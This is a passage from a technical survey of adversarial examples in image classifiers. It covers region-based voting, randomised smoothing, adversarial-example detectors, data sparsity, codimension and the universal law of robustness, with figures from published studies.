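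*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar comparison at smaller perturbation budgets, using recordings from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. The sites were about ten times less sensitive to perturbations than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. They may be more sensitive than measured, because the attacks relied on an approximate model of each site. However, each attack targeted a single site, and recognising an object probably depends on many, so these results do not show that the monkey would misidentify the images.

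### Viewing time, processing and features

Extra viewing time does not fully protect people. Veerabadran and colleagues found a bias even when people had no time limit, and Gaziv and colleagues found that changing the exposure from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference. Brief exposure does make errors easier to produce, and Elsayed and colleagues suggest that, given time, feedback connections in the brain may correct them. Alternatively, they suggest, people with unlimited time may have different weaknesses, which attacks designed on feedforward networks (those without feedback connections) do not expose.

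The experiments do not isolate the effect of feedback, because people differ from these networks in many other ways. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that people learn from richer experience, use vision for more than naming objects and perceive scenes in three dimensions. Feedback is also not necessary for narrowing the gap, since adversarial training made ResNet-50 respond to perturbations much more like people do without adding feedback connections. People still needed perturbations about twice as large as those needed by a second network trained in the same way.

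The comparison between ordinary and adversarially trained networks is the best evidence that people and ordinary networks rely on partly different features. The participants, the limit on perturbation size and the network design were the same, so neither limited eyesight nor limited time can explain why only the perturbations from adversarially trained networks changed people's answers. This fits the idea that ordinary networks also use predictive patterns that people ignore.

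However, adversarial training does not make a network's categories match those of people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two adversarially trained networks disagreed. For example, one network might favour "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people chose between the same two labels. Each of the four networks used to make the pictures agreed with people about half the time. The average had to be 50%, because the two networks gave opposite answers on every picture, but one network could have matched people much better than the others, and none did.

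Seventeen other adversarially trained networks provide a fairer comparison because they were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures were not slightly altered photographs, so they lay outside the region where adversarial training constrains a network's answers. Among the seventeen networks, those with higher robust accuracy did not tend to agree more with people.

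## What a classifier that judges one input at a time cannot detect

A point-wise classifier computes its answer from the one input it receives, without comparing that answer with those it would give to nearby inputs. Image networks normally work this way. They output a label and a confidence score. The score doesn't measure the image's distance to the decision boundary or to the training data, although people tend to read it as a sign of how typical the image is of its class.

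A linear classifier with two classes, for example, commonly turns its score g into a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−g)). The classifier from the first section, with weights (3, 4) and constant −2, gave the image (0.5, 0.25) a score of 0.5, which is a confidence of 62%. Multiplying the weights and the constant by ten raises the confidence to 99.3% but leaves the boundary where it was, 0.1 from the image. The original classifier also gives 99.3% to the image (1, 1), whose margin is 1. The same confidence can therefore correspond to margins that differ by a factor of ten. The formula also has no term for the training images, so (1, 1) would get 99.3% even if no training image were near it.

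A CIFAR-10 network reduces 3,072 pixel values to ten scores. To give an altered cat image exactly the same scores as a truck photograph, an attacker has to satisfy ten equations and can adjust 3,072 values. Any solutions will usually form a set with 3,062 dimensions. This count doesn't guarantee a solution within the perturbation budget, but it shows how little the scores constrain the input. Once the altered cat has the truck's scores, no rule that uses only the scores can distinguish the two images.

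A better network might still label the altered cat correctly, since a person can do so from the image alone. But once a network has mislabeled the image, its output for that image need not contain any sign of the error, although its outputs for nearby images might contain one.

### Voting over a region

Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, examined how a network labels points near an adversarial example. They picked one handwritten 0 at random from the MNIST test set and made altered versions that the network would read as each digit from 1 to 9. They used three attacks by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which look for the smallest change as measured by the number of values altered, the ℓ2 norm or the ℓ∞ norm. They then drew 10,000 random points from a hypercube around each altered digit, allowing every pixel value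 to move by up to r = 0.3, and recorded the network's label for each point.

The network labelled almost all the points around the original digit as "0". It also labelled a majority of the points around most of the altered digits as "0", although it labelled the altered digits themselves as something else.

Cao and Gong turned this observation into a defence. Their region-based classifier draws 1,000 points around an input, labels each one with the ordinary network, and returns the most common label. They increased r until accuracy on unaltered validation images began to fall below the ordinary network's, and settled on 0.3 for MNIST and 0.02, about five brightness steps, for CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered test images stayed at 99.4% for MNIST and 90.1% for CIFAR-10.

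They then attacked 100 test images from each collection, aiming for each of the nine wrong labels in turn. The attacks targeted the ordinary network, and the table gives the share that produced the intended label:

| Targeted attack | MNIST, point-wise | MNIST, region vote | CIFAR-10, point-wise | CIFAR-10, region vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, fewest values changed | 100% | 19.1% | 100% | 6.3% |
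| Carlini–Wagner, smallest ℓ2 | 100% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner, smallest ℓ∞ | 100% | 0.1% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Repeated gradient steps | 99.9% | 0.1% | 100% | 29% |
| Saliency map (JSMA) | 100% | 53% | 100% | 78% |

The vote did best against the attacks that made the smallest changes. JSMA, which changes a few pixels by a large amount, altered about four times as many values on MNIST as the comparable Carlini–Wagner attack and succeeded far more often against the vote. Cao and Gong suggest that larger changes move an image further past the boundary, where fewer of the surrounding points have the true label. The vote also did worse when the attacker would accept any wrong label, and in that case the Carlini–Wagner attack that changes the fewest values succeeded on 95% of the MNIST digits.

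### Why the vote implies a curved boundary

A flat boundary could not produce these majorities. Suppose an adversarial image x′ lies just past a flat boundary. If a sample x′ + v lands on the true side, the opposite sample, x′ − v, is deeper on the wrong side than x′. Every vote for the true label is therefore paired with a vote against it, and some pairs have both samples on the wrong side, so the true label gets less than half the votes, however close x′ is to the boundary.

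This argument works for any neighbourhood that is symmetric around x′, including with some curved boundaries. If the true class fills a convex part of the neighbourhood, a flat surface through x′ can have all of that part on one side, so the true label gets at most half the votes. A majority for the true label therefore means that the true class wraps around x′ and the wrong class's region bulges in to reach it. The bulge can still be part of one large connected region, as the path experiments described earlier suggest.

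The digit experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because its neighbourhoods were not symmetric. Cao and Gong kept pixel values between 0 and 1, and most MNIST pixels are pure black or white. Black pixels could therefore only become brighter and white pixels only darker, by 0.15 on average. If all 784 pixels were at one of the two extremes, the average shift would have an ℓ2 length of 4.2, about twice that of the typical Carlini–Wagner perturbation. If this shift happened to lead back towards "0", most of the neighbourhood could be classified as "0" even with a flat boundary.

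The CIFAR-10 neighbourhood was much closer to symmetric, because pixel values could change by at most 0.02 and most pixels in a photograph are further than that from pure black or white. In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) repeated the vote on 100 CIFAR-10 images altered by a minimal ℓ2 attack. The ordinary network mislabelled all of them, but the vote gave the true label for 71%.

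He and colleagues also searched outwards from individual images along random directions (1,000 for CIFAR-10) until the label changed. From a typical image altered by the minimal attack, a short step in nearly every direction led back to the original class. If the boundary had been flat, about half the directions would have led away from it.

The curvature needed for this is small, because the effects of many directions add up. If a boundary has curvature κ in some sideways direction, it departs from a flat surface by about ½κt² at a sideways distance t. For a random sample with sideways components v₁, v₂ and so on, the total departure is about

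½(κ₁v₁² + κ₂v₂² + … ).

In the CIFAR-10 neighbourhood, each component has a typical size of 0.02/√3, or about 0.0115. Suppose x′ lies 0.01 past the boundary. If the boundary is flat, about 19% of the samples land on the true side. If it instead curves around x′ with κ = 0.1 in all 3,071 sideways directions, as gently as a sphere of radius 10, about 82% do. Each direction contributes only about 0.0000067, but together they contribute 0.02, twice the distance to the boundary.

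Only the sum of the boundary's curvatures across directions matters. Curvatures of opposite sign partly cancel, and a few strongly curved directions could supply most of the sum, which would fit the curvature measured on older networks.

### Attacks that go further past the boundary

By the same calculation, an attacker could defeat the vote by moving x′ farther past this boundary. If x′ lies 0.05 past it instead of 0.01, only about 0.5% of the samples land on the true side. That distance is still small compared with the average ℓ2 perturbation of 0.19 in Cao and Gong's CIFAR-10 experiment.

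Cao and Gong tested this themselves by enlarging existing perturbations. The best version succeeded in 64% of cases on MNIST, at twice the original size, and in 85% on CIFAR-10, at 2.8 times. Enlarging the perturbations further reduced success, because the images passed through the intended class into another one. A different version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, designed to produce a confident wrong answer, reached 100% on both datasets. It needed about 70% more noise on MNIST and twice as much on CIFAR-10. Some of the altered digits no longer looked like the original to a person, so the true success rates on MNIST are lower.

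He and colleagues designed an attack on the vote that searches for a small change that makes the network mislabel both the image and the region around it. The vote labelled only 1% of MNIST digits and 5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under this attack. The CIFAR-10 perturbations averaged about 1.1 brightness steps per value, compared with 0.8 for the minimal attack, so making the wrong answer stable over the region took less than 40% more distortion. On MNIST it took about twice as much distortion as the minimal attack. Adding adversarial training to the vote raised accuracy to 10% on MNIST but left it at 5% on CIFAR-10.

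Errors near ordinary images therefore extend beyond thin slivers along the boundary. A little further into the wrong class's region, that class fills most of a small neighbourhood around a point.

### Randomised smoothing

Cao and Gong measured how often their vote withstood particular attacks, but they had no proof that it would withstand others. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a guarantee for votes over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every direction. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the base network is most likely to give to a noisy copy of the input. Earlier researchers had proved guarantees for the same method, but with smaller radii than it achieves.

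Take two classes, A and B, and suppose the base network answers A with probability p, greater than ½, on noisy copies of x. An attacker then moves the image to x + δ. The noise is now centred on x + δ, and the smoothed classifier still answers A as long as the base network does so on more than half of the new copies. The proof finds the worst case:

1. Moving the centre makes some points more likely and others less likely. The ratio of a point's new probability density to its old one depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of δ, and it rises with that distance.
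2. To lose as many votes for A as possible, the base network would have to answer A exactly where this ratio is lowest. The worst possible network therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with A on the side away from the attacker's move.
3. Along the direction of δ, the noise is an ordinary bell curve. If A has probability p, the flat boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a fraction p of a bell curve lies.
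4. After the move, A has probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). This stays above ½ exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

The guaranteed radius is therefore

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 0.58. If p falls to 0.9, R falls to 0.32.

The proof assumes nothing about the base network, so it works for networks too large for other certification methods. The radius cannot be improved without more information, because the worst-case network in step 2 gives the same p and changes its answer just beyond R. Cohen and colleagues also prove that smoothing a linear classifier leaves it unchanged, as expected from the argument from opposite samples. Smoothing can correct a base network's error at x + δ only where that network's boundary is not flat.

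The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. In a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of 97, while a perturbation of length 0.58, spread evenly, changes each value by less than half a brightness step. The base network therefore has to learn to classify very noisy images, and it loses some accuracy. In the 2019 experiments, the best smoothed network for a radius of 0.5 classified 67% of ImageNet test images correctly and certified 49% at that radius. For a radius of 3, the figures were 44% and 12%.

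Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Even if every copy gets the same label, the largest radius they can certify with that many copies is about 3.8σ, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on their hardware.

A certificate guarantees that the smoothed classifier's answer is constant around an input, but not that the answer is right. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier by the certified radius of the wrong label around the adversarial image. An image may therefore have been tampered with even if its certified radius is unusually large. Symmetric Gaussian noise also certifies only ℓ2 balls. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training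 and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify other shapes and a series of negative results about smoothing.

### Searching the neighbourhood for signs of an attack

A detector seems to have an easier task than a robust classifier because it only has to reject an altered image, not recover the true label. If the region of input space around an adversarial image is unusual, a detector could examine that region.

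Distance to the nearest decision boundary is a poor way to tell whether an input is adversarial. On a CIFAR-10 network, *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) found an average ℓ2 distance of 0.27 for natural images and 0.37 for adversarial ones. The attack had a fixed budget of 8/255. On average it crossed the boundary 43% of the way along its path, then continued past it.

Roth and colleagues looked instead at how noise changes the scores. When they added noise to an adversarial image, the true class's score tended to rise relative to the wrong class's, while a natural image's scores did not shift in any consistent direction. The true class did not usually become the top class, so a simple vote would not have recovered it. This differs from Cao and Gong's result, probably because minimal attacks stop much closer to the boundary.

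A test based on these shifts detected 93.8% to 99.1% of adversarial images for three CIFAR-10 networks and at least 99.6% for five ImageNet networks, with false alarms on fewer than 2% of natural images. Roth and colleagues then designed perturbations that would still work after the detector added its noise. Detection on CIFAR-10 fell to 71% to 81%, and false alarms rose to 2.8% to 4.5%. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that other researchers later exposed flaws in the test with an attack designed using full knowledge of it. They objected to the assumption that a test built for certain adversarial examples will work for all of them.

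Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, tried to detect adversarial images by checking for two properties that natural images typically combine. Random noise rarely changes a natural image's label, but a gradient search can change it within a few steps. Noise should change the label of an adversarial image just past the boundary, while one deep enough to withstand noise should need too many steps to leave its new class. The detector rejects an image that lacks either property.

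When attackers did not know about the detector, it caught over 97% of ImageNet attacks with a budget of 0.03 while wrongly rejecting 5% of natural images. Yu and colleagues also attacked it with a method that tried to pass both tests, using a budget of 0.1, which often left visible distortion. Settings that passed the noise test tended to fail the other one, but in the worst case the detector caught only 49% of these attacks with 20% false alarms, and 26% with 10% false alarms. Rejecting images at random at those rates would catch 20% and 10%.

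He and colleagues used more information about an input's surroundings. They trained a small network, the detector, on the distances to the decision boundary in many random directions and on the classes beyond it. When they trained the detector on images made by their own attack on region voting, it missed between 1.2% and 14.5% of such images on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and wrongly flagged 3.6% to 10.3% of natural images. When they trained it only on minimal attacks, it missed 74% of the images from their own attack on an ordinary MNIST network and 57% on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. They did not test the detector against an attacker who adapts to it, and they leave open whether such an attacker could imitate the surroundings of a natural image.

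### Why detection is hard

An attacker who knows about a detector can look for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) surveyed ten detectors and concluded that the properties their designers thought were intrinsic to adversarial examples are not intrinsic. Many of the detectors failed even when the attacker did not know which one was in use.

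That survey left open whether an eleventh detector might work. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gave a general reason to doubt it. Tramèr counts a detector as robust on an image if it accepts and correctly labels the original, and either rejects or correctly labels every version within a distance ε. He shows how to turn any such detector into a classifier robust to changes of up to ε/2.

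The classifier receives a possibly altered image x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier returns the detector's label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label.

To see why this works, suppose x̂ is within ε/2 of an original x on which the detector is robust. The search always finds something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Anything it finds is within ε/2 of x̂, and therefore within ε of x. The detector correctly labels every image it accepts within that distance, including the one the search finds. The same argument shows that an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

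Conversely, a classifier robust to changes of ε/2 gives a detector robust to changes of ε. The detector rejects any image within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. Detection and classification are therefore equally hard, except for a factor of two in the distance and the computation the searches require.

Tramèr uses the result to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, but the best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. Of the 14 published detectors he examined, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed, though none of their designers had claimed such a breakthrough.

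Roth and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network, for example, was 96.2% accurate, and its detector had a 0.2% false-alarm rate and missed 0.9% of attacks. Taken at face value, these figures imply a robust accuracy of at least 95% at 8/255, and so that a classifier with 95% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists. The same calculation gives only about 63% when it uses the results of their own defence-aware attack, and that figure no longer conflicts with the 79%.

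For larger perturbations, the standard is the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, which has 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. A claim that a detector exceeds this accuracy at 16/255 implies that a better classifier exists than any on the list. Conversely, that network could be turned into a slow detector with the same robust accuracy at 16/255, but the detector would reject or mislabel about a quarter of unaltered images.

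The theorem does not rule out a practical detector without an equally efficient classifier, because its construction relies on searches that are intractable for a deep network. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to gain robustness by using more computation at inference time, and that the evidence suggests the main limit is a shortage of data. The construction needs no more training data than the detector did, so a detector that became robust despite that shortage would be as surprising as a classifier that did.

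## How sparse training data leave the boundary undetermined

Errors may lie close to natural images simply because nothing in the training data rules them out. The argument has four premises:

1. Natural images fill a tiny part of pixel space.
2. The training loss depends on the network's answers at the training images and nowhere else.
3. Away from those images, the network's answers depend on its architecture, its starting weights and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights).
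4. Many different boundaries therefore fit the training data equally well, and some of them pass close to natural images.

A linear classifier illustrates this. Suppose each training input has 3,072 values. The first is 1 or −1, depending on the class, and the rest are 0. The classifier gives the first value a weight of 1 and every other value a weight of c. Any c classifies every training input correctly, because c only multiplies zeros. For the same reason, the gradient of the loss with respect to c is zero, so plain gradient descent leaves c at its starting value. By the margin formula, every training input lies 1/√(1 + 3071c²) from the boundary. That distance is 1 if c starts at 0 and about 0.18 if c starts at 0.1, though both values fit the training data equally well.

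The example also shows a gap in the argument. The data allow the boundary to pass close to natural images but do not force it to, and a penalty on large weights would shrink c and move the boundary away. Since the measurements show a close boundary at nearly every image in ordinary networks, something in the training process must bring it there.

Whatever determines the boundary's position away from the data must be largely the same from one network to the next, because enlarged perturbations made for one network transferred well to another in the split-half MNIST experiment. If the position depended only on each network's random starting weights, those perturbations would have done little better than noise.

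### How much of pixel space the data cover

An attacker with a budget of 8/255 in ℓ∞ can reach every point in a cube around the image with sides of 16/255. Sixteen such cubes span one axis of the unit cube, so filling a d-dimensional unit cube takes 16^d. For CIFAR-10 images, d = 3,072, so it would take about 10^3699 cubes to fill the input space, while the training set has 50,000 images.

If the images of a class filled a unit cube of only 20 dimensions, covering it would take 16^20, or about 10^24, small cubes with sides of 1/16. With one image per small cube, the 5,000 training images in each class would be enough to cover a three-dimensional cube, and the 300 million synthetic images used to train the best network on RobustBench would be enough for a seven-dimensional one.

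Estimates of the true dimension vary with the method. Salvatore and colleagues estimated about 20 for CIFAR-10 classes from the distances between neighbouring images, but only about 10 from how the images' variance spreads over different directions. For larger photographs of scenes, the same two methods gave about 45 and 20. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) cites estimates of slightly more than 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. By any of these estimates, nearly all directions in pixel space lead off the manifold.

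The covering count exaggerates the difficulty, because natural images do not fill a unit cube and a network does not need a training image near every test image. An ordinary network labels about 95% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, although most of them probably have no training image within 8/255. Networks therefore generalize well between training images on the manifold of natural images. Anyone who attributes adversarial examples to sparse data has to explain why networks do so much worse a short distance off that manifold.

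### Directions that lead off the manifold

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) attribute adversarial examples to codimension, the difference between the dimension of pixel space and that of the manifold of natural images. An attacker who can move any natural image by up to ε can reach every point in a tube of radius ε around the manifold. A robust classifier has to be right throughout that tube, which has as many dimensions as pixel space, however few the manifold has.

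"On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples" models adversarial training as a method that guarantees correct answers only inside balls of radius ε around the training images. It compares these balls with the tube of all points within ε of the data manifold. For a fixed number of images, it proves that the share of the tube inside the balls goes to zero as the codimension (the number of dimensions of the space minus that of the manifold) grows. For example, if the manifold is a flat two-dimensional sheet in d dimensions, and the training points form a square grid just fine enough for the balls to cover the sheet, the balls cover at most about π/d of the tube. That is 31% in 10 dimensions, 3% in 100 and 0.1% in 3,072.

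The balls cover the sheet but miss most of the tube because, in high dimensions, almost all of the tube's volume lies near its outer surface. With 3,070 directions at right angles to the sheet, only 0.99^3070 of the volume, about 4 × 10^−14, lies within 0.99ε of the sheet. At a height of 0.99ε, a ball of radius ε centred on a training point extends only 0.14ε to each side, so it covers only the points almost directly above that training point.

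A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point can work with much less data than the ball-based method. Suppose the two classes lie on two parallel flat sheets, each of k dimensions. A ball around a training point can extend only halfway to the other sheet before it includes points that belong to the other class. The nearest-neighbour rule works wherever the closest training point has the right label, even if that point is further away than half the gap. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that the ball-based method needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many training points, or about a thousand times as many for k = 20.

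They tested these ideas on small artificial problems. Networks trained normally to separate two concentric circles became steadily easier to fool as the researchers added dimensions around the circles. They also adversarially trained networks on 450 points from two parallel planes. Perturbations no larger than those allowed in training could still fool these networks, and smaller ones were enough as the codimension grew. Increasing the number of points to 6,498 helped, but the networks were never as robust as a nearest-neighbour classifier that used the original 450.

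In the circle problem, 88% of perturbations pointed within 10 degrees of a right angle to the circle at codimension 1, and 93% did so at codimension 500. The first figure is informative because only 11% of random directions would fall within that range. The second is weak evidence because more than 99.9% of random directions would do so at codimension 500, where only one of the 501 dimensions runs along the circle at any point.

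Their theorems also describe a worst case, in which the classifier may give any answer outside the balls. Real networks generalise beyond the balls. The best adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 resists attack on most test images, none of which it saw in training. The nearest-neighbour rule is also vulnerable to attack. On MNIST it kept 78% accuracy on images on which an adversarially trained network scored zero, but those images were designed to fool the network. When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell attacked the nearest-neighbour classifier directly, they fooled it, but the same images did not fool the network.

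### Whether a better boundary exists

If images of different classes nearly touched, no boundary could stay far from both, and more data would not help. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images with different labels in four collections, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a subset of ImageNet classes:

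| Collection | Closest pair of training images | Closest test and training image | Usual attack budget | Closest training pair, in budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 | 36 |

The figures for SVHN and ImageNet exclude a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. With those images excluded, every dataset has room for a decision boundary far enough from the examples that the attacker cannot push any of them across it.

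Yang and colleagues also prove that such a boundary exists whenever any two images of different classes are at least 2r apart. Their proof uses a classifier that measures the distance from an input to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. Moving a cat image by less than r leaves it less than r from a cat and more than 2r − r = r from every image of another class, so the classifier still labels it "cat".

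This classifier needs every possible cat image, and nobody has them all. With only the training images to compare against, it becomes the nearest-neighbour rule in raw pixels, which recognises photographs poorly. The measured distances come from samples, and a larger sample could contain closer pairs. Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements do not guarantee perfect accuracy on all images of the same kind, but they point out that very close pairs must be rare, since the test sets contain almost none.

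Overlapping classes therefore cannot explain why ordinary networks fail on these test sets. Yang and colleagues blame the training methods. The three most robust methods they tried did much better on training images than on test images, and dropout narrowed that difference for two of them.

### An attempt to fill the empty regions

In *Explaining Adversarial Vulnerability with a Data Sparsity Hypothesis*, Paknezhad, Ngo and colleagues (2021) attribute adversarial examples to the large regions of input space without training data and to the many redundant parameters that allow networks to draw different boundaries through those regions. They consider the ideal boundary to be smooth and as far as possible from every class.

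To push networks towards it, they added Gaussian noise to the training images and used the noisy copies as extra unlabelled points. They penalised the network for changing its output quickly near any training image or noisy copy. The average distance to the boundary, as a fraction of the image's length, rose from 0.20 to 0.46 on MNIST, from 0.012 to 0.033 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.009 to 0.022 on Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes.

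Robust accuracy improved much more on CIFAR-10 than on Imagenette. Among CIFAR-10 images that the network had first labelled correctly, the share it still labelled correctly under a repeated-gradient attack rose from 1.5% to 43.6%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.2% to 84.0%. On Imagenette, the share still labelled correctly under attack was only 0.55%, compared with 67% for adversarial training.

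The networks in these comparisons got both a smoothness penalty and the noise points, so the comparisons can't separate their effects. A better test kept a stronger smoothness penalty fixed and varied only the noise points. Adding them increased the distance to the boundary by 12% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on Imagenette. Injecting noise into the network's hidden layers instead increased it by 24% and 64%. Most of the benefit may therefore come from smoothing the network in general rather than from filling empty regions of pixel space.

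The MNIST result in that test is not credible. The reported distance to the boundary averaged 5.6 times the image's length without the noise points and 10.8 times with them. Two images cannot be further apart than the sum of their lengths, so digits of other classes lie much closer than the reported distances, and the attack must have missed them.

The noise points were also very far from the images. Paknezhad and colleagues describe adding noise to every pixel value with a standard deviation of three times the average distance between two images. In 3,072 dimensions, such noise typically moves a point 3 × √3072, or about 166, times that average distance. Adversarial examples lie very close to natural images, so adding points this far away is a poor test of whether a lack of nearby data causes them.

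### How many samples robustness needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found a simple problem in which the data are provably enough for ordinary accuracy but not for robust accuracy. The two classes are round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, centred at θ and −θ, where θ has length √d. The standard deviation σ in every direction is of order d^(1/4), so the clouds are wide.

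Suppose d is 10,000, every value in θ is 1 or −1, and σ is 5. A learner has only one example from the class centred on θ and uses it as the weight vector w of a linear classifier.

1. The vector w equals θ plus noise. The noise is nearly at right angles to θ, so a new example from the same class gets an average score of about w·θ ≈ 10,000.
2. The score varies around that average with a standard deviation of σ‖w‖, or about 2,550. The average is almost four standard deviations above zero, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time.
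3. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε lowers the score most by moving each value by ε against the sign of its weight. The score then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is about 40,700 and comes mostly from the noise in w. With ε = 0.25 the fall is about 10,200, and accuracy drops to roughly half.
4. If the learner averages ten examples, the noise in w shrinks by a factor of √10. The sum of the absolute weights falls to about 15,100, so the same attack lowers the score by only 3,800. The remaining score is more than six standard deviations above zero, and the classifier is almost always right.

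One training example is enough to point the weight vector w in roughly the right direction, but it leaves small errors in thousands of individual weights. These errors mostly cancel on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can choose an input that makes them all add up.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough for robust accuracy in this problem. They also prove that with fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples, any learning method has an expected robust error close to one half, which a classifier could match by always giving the same answer. The theorem does not specify the constants, so √d, about 55 for CIFAR-10, cannot be used to predict how much more data real networks need.

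The need for extra data also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every value is 1 or −1 and matches the pattern for its class slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each value to 1 or −1 removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so it needs only a single example. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, which may be why robust accuracy was high on MNIST years before it was on CIFAR-10.

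In 2018, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood attacks on almost all its training images but only 47% of test images. A shortage of data would produce such a gap. The best robust accuracy has since risen to 73.71% with hundreds of millions of synthetic images, although networks and training methods also changed. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. Some of the extra images can be unlabelled. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split the robust error into one part for wrong answers on unaltered images and another for answers that change under perturbation. A learner can reduce the second part without labels.

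Robust classifiers can be less accurate than standard ones on unaltered inputs, and more data does not necessarily fix this. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved for Gaussian and binary models that extra data can widen the gap between robust and standard classifiers on unaltered inputs. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes cases in which extra data makes the robust classifier itself less accurate on those inputs.

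### Whether spare parameters are to blame

Paknezhad and colleagues list redundant parameters as one cause of adversarial examples. This seems to conflict with a theorem by Bubeck and Sellke, which shows that fitting the data smoothly requires a great many parameters.

They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the steepest slope of a function anywhere. If a classifier's score is 1 at some image and the boundary is where the score is zero, the image's margin is at least 1/L. For a model with p parameters that fits n training examples in d dimensions, the law states that L must be at least of the order of

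√(nd/p).

This leaves out logarithmic factors and a factor for how closely the model fits the data. A model can fit n examples with about n parameters, but L is then at least of the order of √d. To keep L constant as d grows, the model needs about nd parameters.

The theorem assumes that the labels contain some noise and that the model fits them more closely than the noise should allow. It also assumes isoperimetry, a property of Gaussian clouds, spheres and some curved manifolds. Under isoperimetry, a function without steep slopes has almost the same value over nearly all of the distribution. The idea of the proof is easiest to see with random labels of 1 and −1:

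1. Fix one function with slope at most L. Since it is nearly constant over the data, at least one of the two labels must be a rare output, with a probability of about e^(−d/L²) or less.
2. To fit all n examples, the function has to produce that rare output on a sizeable share of them. The chance of this is at most about e^(−nd/L²).
3. A family of N functions has at most N times that chance of containing one that fits. For a model with p parameters, log N is roughly p, so a fit is very unlikely unless p is at least about nd/L².

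The two claims about parameters are compatible. Too few parameters force the function to be steep, while having plenty allows a smooth fit but does not guarantee that training will find it. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) cites theoretical work by Bombari and colleagues on two simplified kinds of network. One becomes robust once p reaches about nd, but the other stays non-robust however many parameters it has.

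A large L also does not imply that the boundary is near natural images, because the steepest slope could be somewhere else. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data while its average squared slope over the data distribution is exponentially small. Peter describes a newer result by von Berg and colleagues (2026) that concerns the boundary directly. It covers classifiers that fit all n examples exactly and come from a finite set whose size has logarithm p, with p at least n. For these classifiers, the average distance to the boundary is at most of the order of p/(n√d). This proves that the boundary passes close to the data, but only for small models, since the limit loosens as p grows.

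Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with real networks in what they call a highly speculative exercise. They assumed that MNIST has 15 to 150 effective dimensions and predicted that a robust network would need 10^6 to 10^7 parameters. In earlier experiments by other researchers, networks became robust at 2 × 10^5 to 3 × 10^6 parameters. For ImageNet they predicted at least 10^10 to 10^11 parameters, when the largest robustly trained networks had 10^8 to 10^9. The law concerns ℓ2 distances and training error, while the experiments measured robust accuracy on test images under ℓ∞ perturbations.

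Later theorems weaken some of the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption, but Peter notes that its bound no longer depends on d for models of limited size. Peter's version keeps the original rate for several broader kinds of data, including samples that depend on one another.

### Tests with nearly unlimited data

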